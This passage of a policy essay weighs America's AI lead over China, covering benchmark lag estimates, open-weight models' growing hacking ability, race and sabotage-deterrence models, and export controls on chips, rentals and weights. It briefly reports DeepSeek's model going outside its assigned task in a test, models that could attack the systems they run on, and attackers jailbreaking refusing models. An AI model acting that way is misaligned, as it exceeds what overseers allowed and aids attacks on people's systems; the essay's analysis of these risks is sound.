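Researchers usually measure the lead in months. They take the follower's score on a set of tests, find the leader's first model with a similar score, and count the months between the two releases. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese models currently trail American ones by about as much as open models trail closed ones. The two gaps could diverge if an American company published a leading model's weights or a Chinese company stopped publishing its own.

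The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates that the United States leads in general AI ability by roughly seven months. DeepSeek's own technical paper gives a gap of three to six months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

The most careful public work on hacking is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and others to an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few of these simulations, and because a model may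 stall when it loses track of a long plan even if it has the hacking skill.

Other estimates of the gap fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The research firm Lyptus compared models by the length of task they can complete, in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), measures the gap from the announcement of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview.

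| Source | Model that is behind | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, cited by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | General ability | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
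| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models generally | Hacking, length of task | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building complete exploits | About 5 months |

UK AISI thinks the gap on hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest further narrowing, but Epoch used different tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model, so it has reasons to present GLM-5.3 as both close behind and reckless, but its estimate is in line with the others.

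Attackers using open models can make up some of the few months' lag behind the best closed models by spending more on computing. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that open models lag by the same 5.7 months, so they should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. But when Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open models gain roughly as much from a larger token budget, an attacker willing to pay for it could erase the lag on many tasks.

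Chinese models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek's model got less far than a second-tier American model seven months older, so a low price doesn't always make up for weaker performance.

Chinese models may not lag American ones on some tasks. The Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in practice web applications and set AI models to find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of five American models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The firm ran the models inside its own attack system and did not test Anthropic's models, so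 the result is weak evidence of who leads overall. DeepSeek's model also went outside its assigned task more often than the others, which would matter more to defenders than to criminals.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models but ahead of every earlier open-weight model. They published the assessment a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before its weights were due.

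ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved it on any of them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

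The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had first completed in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

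UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They ran only part of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. The model's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. As with Mythos Preview, finishing The Last Ones shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows which country has the more capable models. An attacker, however, chooses between an American model that may refuse and a weaker Chinese one that will probably comply, so Kimi K3 may be the better tool for someone who can't jailbreak the American one.

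Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the assessment as evidence that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models." He was right, but that lead does not make a hospital with an old network any safer. The hospital is in danger as soon as criminals can download a model good enough to break in. The risk to most organisations depends on how capable the weaker model has become, rather than on the gap between the two countries, which is the basis of the leadership argument.

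### What defenders can do in sixteen weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. That gave defenders 111 days between the first model to finish The Last Ones and an open-weight model that could sometimes do it. The lag was longer, about five months, when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about level with the 16 that UK AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

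Defenders did use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But the patches had to reach customers' machines. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that, after a patch became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 per cent were still unpatched after a year.

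Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw on the first day and the software's maker needed 30 days to write a patch. Organisations would then have had 81 days to install it, and at Verizon's pace more than a third would still have been exposed when the window closed. If the partner had found the flaw on day 60, organisations would have had only 21 days to install the patch, and about three-quarters would still have been exposed. GLM-5.3, which is closer to Mythos Preview than Kimi K3 is, came out about a month later, so measuring the window to its release gives organisations somewhat more time.

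Publishing security fixes can also help attackers who have weaker models. Epoch's Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model compromised six recent releases by itself, using about $1,000 of computing. It didn't need to be able to find the flaws unaided, because the fixes pointed to them. So when defenders use a better model to find and fix thousands of flaws, they also show attackers with weaker models where to look, and the benefit depends on how quickly the fixes reach users.

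The third premise is true, but the time is short and mostly helps organisations that can act within weeks. UK AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", which is about right for a cloud company, but the lag is too short to help much with anything that takes years to build. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Seven months' warning of a new way to track submarines would not be enough time to redesign one.

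### A model of a race

The fourth premise, that a leader has room to be cautious, has a well-known formal model. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everybody.

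The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. The follower can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it an almost 40 per cent chance of a safe victory and an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower takes the risk.

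To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4. The follower could then win only by going just below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / *e*

If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. This is the best theoretical support for the leadership argument. But halving the enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect with no change in the lead.

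More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so can better information. Suppose that enmity is still 0.5, capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50 per cent risk, while five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80 per cent risk. If two teams can see each other's capability, the average risk rises to about 67 per cent, because a team in a close race cuts its precautions to almost nothing. This suggests that publishing monthly figures on China's lag could increase the risk.

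The model assumes that one team wins once and that nothing afterwards matters. This doesn't fit hacking, since GLM-5.3 arrived months after Mythos Preview and was still useful to criminals. It better fits a race to build an AI that its makers might lose control of, because the first serious failure could affect everyone. The model also takes capability as fixed, so the follower can't copy the leader, and assumes that precautions only slow developers down, though some also make a product more reliable, which customers pay for. Relaxing either assumption would change the numbers a good deal, but it would probably still be true that a lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it to be more careful.

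### Spending the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies should slow down together, but by no more than their lead over China, since otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore also wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter, also argues for pacing.

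By a rough calculation, a four-month American pause would cut a seven-month lead to three months if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. If half their progress came from copying American models, they would advance by only two months' worth during the pause, and the lead would still be five months. The more Chinese developers rely on copying American models, the less a pause would shorten the lead. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

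In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would ever be enough. Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. Whenever the benchmarks show China behind, someone mentions its engineers, its electricity or its data, and Qian responds to each point. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Much of Chinese developers' training data comes from the same, mostly Western, internet that American companies use.

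Qian attributes the problem more to anxiety than to calculation, which fits the government's behaviour quite well. Even the low estimates put the lead at three or four months, yet the June order asks companies for at most 30 days of early access, and only if they agree. They can also keep training their next model during the review. One reasonable reply is that an official who uses up a lead and turns out to be wrong can't get it back. But that reasoning would justify never using any of the lead, and then the lead can't be a reason to expect caution.

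Another difficulty is that the seven-month lead is the country's, not any one company's. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, while Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview. In terms of the race model, the second team is another American company, only weeks behind the leader. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. The companies would have to slow down together, which exposes them to antitrust suits, or the government would have to require them to slow down.

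*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, and notes that governments' incentives when they sign an agreement to slow down may depend heavily on the size of that lead.

### Does the leader set the rules?

The country with the best models would find it easier to set rules if everyone used those models. But Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

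Most OpenRouter customers shop around, so that share overstates China's position in the overall market. Still, the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance buyers want. Washington can impose testing on a company that needs the American market or American chips, but it has much less influence over a foreign business that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines.

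### Can the United States keep its lead?

The US lead has lasted longer than many people expected. CFR suggests it may even be growing, because American companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models faster. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs can get close to the rival at low cost, but it needs some other source of progress to get ahead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser take the opposite view. They say the gap narrowed over three years of tightening chip controls, which may have pushed China to build a cheaper system of its own. UK AISI's figures do show a narrower gap on hacking, though nobody can observe how wide it would have been without the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to industrial strengths that no model can quickly replace. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, leads in batteries and power generation, and is on track for about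 45 per cent of global manufacturing by 2030.

Those strengths matter more for factories and armies than for who trains the best model next year. The fifth premise looks fairly safe for general ability over the next year or two. It is less certain for any particular skill, as A Security's test suggests, and a country that is ahead on average can still be surprised by a rival's lead in one skill.

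### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one country pulled far ahead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. They would fear that the leader could use a vastly more capable AI to dominate them, or lose control of it, and would act before either happened. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

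The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building large data centres away from cities. They also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen the American economy.

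If they are right, a rival can tolerate a small lead, but a decisive one makes the leader a target. Each month added to the lead would then improve US safety less than the last, and could eventually reduce it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weak points. A missile launch is visible, but a rival might not notice that an AI project had become dangerous until too late, especially if the advance came from a better algorithm instead of a larger data centre. The rival might also attack an ordinary project by mistake. Sabotage might only delay a developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Generous and colleagues worry about deterrence more generally because AI might make it impossible to tell who was behind an attack, or help an attacker prevent any response.

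Sabotage threats also do nothing to stop criminals from using open-weight models. They are relevant to a contest between governments over AI far more powerful than today's. The proposal is a plausible description of that contest, but relying on it would be unwise.

### Turning discoveries into defence

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, offer the most practical version of the leadership argument in Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026). They accept that discoveries made with AI will spread quickly to rivals, and they call leading at the frontier "essential but insufficient". They want the government to build a "conversion machine", meaning the institutional capacity to anticipate breakthroughs, judge which ones matter, and turn them into working defences and other security tools before rivals do.

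Generous and colleagues argue that a government might have to look for dangerous discoveries itself. Human experts used to be a fair guide to what other human experts could achieve, but nobody has a theory of what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find, so the only way to know is to try. Trying is also becoming cheap when answers are easy to check. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of those algorithms would be worthless, but one good one would be enough to break a code.

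This affects the second premise, because the leader meets a danger first only if it looks for it. In 2025 the three thought the national laboratories lacked the computing power and procurement rules to search for dangers at the necessary scale. They work at one of the laboratories that would get the money, but Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography suggests they have a point, since Anthropic, a private company, found that weakness and then told the government.

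Conversion has its own conflict of interest. An agency that learns of a software flaw early can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for its own spies to use. If it keeps the flaw secret, others can still exploit it, including anyone who later finds it with a cheaper model. An effort that gathers discoveries for both defence and deterrence, as the RAND researchers want, will face that choice constantly. If the NSA reviews the flaws in secret, outsiders cannot tell which option it chose.

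Much of what is needed to defend against hacking is mundane, including the Treasury's clearing house and people to install updates at hospitals and water utilities. An extra month of lead over China would help those organisations only if someone used it to install fixes on their systems. If they patch at the pace Verizon reported, patching a month faster would help them at least as much, and would still help if the lead disappeared.

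## Can the United States keep advanced AI from its rivals?

A rival can acquire AI capability by buying chips and training its own models, renting chips in another country, stealing a model's weights, training on a model's outputs, downloading published weights, or hiring people who know how to build a model. The United States focuses mainly on controlling chips, whether bought or rented. Those controls have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of computing power, but many chips have still got through, and the US government has changed the rules several times in two years. Its controls on the other routes are weaker or, in some cases, absent.

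### Advanced chips

Governments can control chips more easily than any other part of AI, because only a few companies can make them and they have to be physically shipped. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the restrictions are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

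The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia, the market leader, sold China slower chips that met the 2022 limit, so in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limit to catch them. BIS also extended the controls to parts of the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which was slow for training but had plenty of fast memory, so it was useful for running trained models.

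The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. Exporters needed a licence for each sale. They had to show that American buyers would not face shortages, and the chips had to go through independent testing in the United States, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

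Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. If each approved chip matched an H100, the approved shipments would equal about a fifth of that computing power.

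Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The looser export rules helped China less than critics feared, mainly because Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying the chips. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the licensed H200.

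Congress now wants to take some of that discretion away from the president. By early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed the package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block licences, as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act covers chipmaking machines. Beijing objected in July that the bills threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

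### The machines that make the chips

A ban on selling advanced chips to China would not work for long if China could make equally good ones. The machines for making them come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington could not restrict them effectively by itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added licensing rules for less advanced equipment.

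The United States can also put pressure on foreign manufacturers through its foreign direct product rule, which treats some goods made abroad as subject to American law if their makers used American technology or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment but exempted allies that had similar controls. The Match Act would follow much the same sequence, with a period of negotiation and then American controls that apply abroad.

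Servicing is one of the main points of dispute. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so cutting it off would gradually disable machines that China already owns. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have banned firms like ASML from servicing restricted machines, but Eastland reports that the current version allows it with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, which helps explain why the Dutch government might resist a ban.

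The equipment controls seem to be keeping China's production of advanced AI chips low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for strict controls, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States. Both estimates depend on guesses about factories that outsiders can't inspect, but both imply an enormous shortfall.

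### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Its low estimate is 290,000, and at its high estimate, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power. IFP estimates that smuggled chips provide about 22 per cent of China's AI computing power this year, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That would be about a million H100-equivalents, which is consistent with Epoch's range.

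Customs data provide a partial check on Epoch's median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Part of the gap may exist because the two countries classify the same goods differently. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, it would account for only about 80,000 to 107,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each (my assumption, including the server). Most of the chips in Epoch's estimate must therefore have come by other routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes, including purchases by universities.

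Court records show why inspections miss so much. According to one indictment, an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia-powered servers, and the company showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is continuing.

There were only eight such officers worldwide last year, and just one in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and Congress may pay for up to 65 by the end of 2027. Even 65 people can't watch every data centre, so tracking the chips themselves would help more. Nvidia and others in the industry had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. It now says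 it will require many cloud companies outside the United States to use tracking software. On 1 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, but said Nvidia had obeyed the law (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could apparently rent access to Nvidia chips that it could not buy. A data centre in Malaysia would import the chips, and engineers in Beijing would log in and train a model on them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nobody shipped anything to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

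IFP estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they supply about a fifth of the total, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third of the total, so these numbers may well change again.

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. That many H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common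 in training. The rule therefore covers even clusters far too small to train a frontier model.

Data centres that share their workload count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the exporters know about a violation. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

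The rule has two obvious gaps. It exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, but companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance both run recommendation systems and build advanced models. Inspectors will have trouble telling from outside what a rented chip is being used for. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

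The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, but Congress has not passed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS can impose all of the rule on its own. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already banned some of these arrangements, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. The AI Overwatch Act's remote access provisions could settle part of the dispute.

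It is too early to measure the rule's effects. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure, cancelled a $49 million land purchase a day after the rule took effect. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly delayed its GLM-5.5 model, and one source thought the rule could push it into 2027 (Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). But Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, the month the rule began, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

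ChinaTalk estimates that the rule, if enforced, could give the United States six months of lead in computing power. That is plausible, because IFP expects China's computing power to roughly double during 2027. At that rate, losing a fifth of its computing power would set China back about four months, and losing a third would set it back about seven.

The gain in capability would be worth having, but much smaller than the headline suggests. According to a second-hand summary in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), IFP calculates that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would be worth a 13-month lead if Chinese developers did not copy American models. If every doubling of the advantage counts equally, each is worth a little over three months, and cutting China's computing power by a third would add about two months to the lead.

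### The Diffusion rule and the export of weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule tried to control where both chips and weights could go by sorting countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Most countries were in the second tier and faced limits on quantity. The rule effectively barred China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes from buying them.

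The rule also created a new export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would generally have needed a licence to send such weights outside the allied countries. The requirement would have governed where American companies could store copies of their best models, and so how easily they could serve foreign customers from local data centres.

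Companies never had to comply with most of this rule. In May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. Companies had complained about the burden, and several friendly governments resented being placed in the second tier, which included Poland, a NATO member. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

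BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also still has broad powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, including the power to tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a named export. The government used such a letter against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Although there is no longer a general rule on exporting weights, officials can impose a licence requirement on one developer overnight, without the notice that a general rule gives.

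### Stealing the weights

Export licensing does not prevent theft. If China stole a leading model's weights, it would catch up at once, although chip controls would still limit how many copies it could run.

Protecting weights from an ordinary criminal takes good computer security, but a state can also bribe an employee, tamper with hardware before it arrives or spend years on one target. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts and found that such threats exceed what any single company can handle. The measures they propose include:

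- processors that keep weights encrypted while a model is running;
- tamper-resistant hardware modules to hold the weights;
- vetting of staff with access to sensitive systems;
- classified warnings from the government about foreign operations;
- public money for protections that no company could justify commercially.

The participants ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority. The government would make clear in advance how it would respond if a state stole or sabotaged a critical model. This strategy could help, but only if investigators can identify the attacker. The paper discloses that several people who worked on it are employed by Irregular, a security company that sells some of the services the paper recommends. The need for outside testing is still fairly obvious, since a company can't establish by itself that it would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence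 service.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights is an inexpensive protection against theft. At one byte per weight, a copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in about six hours. At a limit of ten megabits per second, the copy would take 26 days, giving staff much longer to notice. The limit would also slow some research, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to loosen it.

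Outsiders cannot tell how well developers protect their model weights, because companies may not detect a theft and have commercial reasons to keep quiet about any they do detect. Gekker and colleagues also want developers to prepare for models that attack the systems they run on, a possibility that no longer seems far-fetched after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Copying a model's outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer learn a great deal from a rival's model without access to its weights. Companies routinely do it legitimately. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign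 adversary.

American accusations became much more specific in 2026. In April the White House accused Beijing of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American AI laboratories, according to The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. China's government rejects the accusations. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

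The companies making these claims compete with the accused and want Washington's help, but only they can see the account records. Their reports are decent evidence that somebody tried to copy their models at scale, but weaker evidence of how much the copying helped, because that depends on what the Chinese companies did with the models' answers.

According to Heffernan, IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of the 13-month lead that American computing power would otherwise give. If so, stopping distillation completely would add about six months to the lead, roughly three times the gain I calculated for the rental rule. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because Chinese developers do not disclose all their training data, which makes it hard to separate copying from better engineering.

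Developers also cannot completely stop rivals from copying a model through its answers, because customers pay for those answers. They can check identities, limit the volume of requests, hide the model's step-by-step reasoning and share information about suspicious accounts, but a determined copier can spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through a reseller. These measures should still make copying harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that they would probably slow Chinese labs' interim releases first, while the limits on rented chips would have more effect on the large training runs behind new flagship models.

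### Published weights

Export controls hardly apply to published weights, because US export law generally does not cover software or information that is freely available. An American company that posts its weights online therefore needs no licence. Changing the law would revive the constitutional argument over publishing encryption code, and it would not affect the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models.

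The government's voluntary framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open-weight models as well. The administration has not explained why. One likely reason is that its 2025 Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish weights, so that foreign customers would build on American models. The framework also depends on giving trusted partners early access, which makes less sense for a model that everyone will soon have.

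The case for publishing models is strong in most respects. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can examine it in ways that a company selling access might not allow. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller countries as a partial hedge against losing access to American models, though they warn that it is more politically exposed than people assume. If American companies do not publish competitive models, these users will mostly choose Chinese ones.

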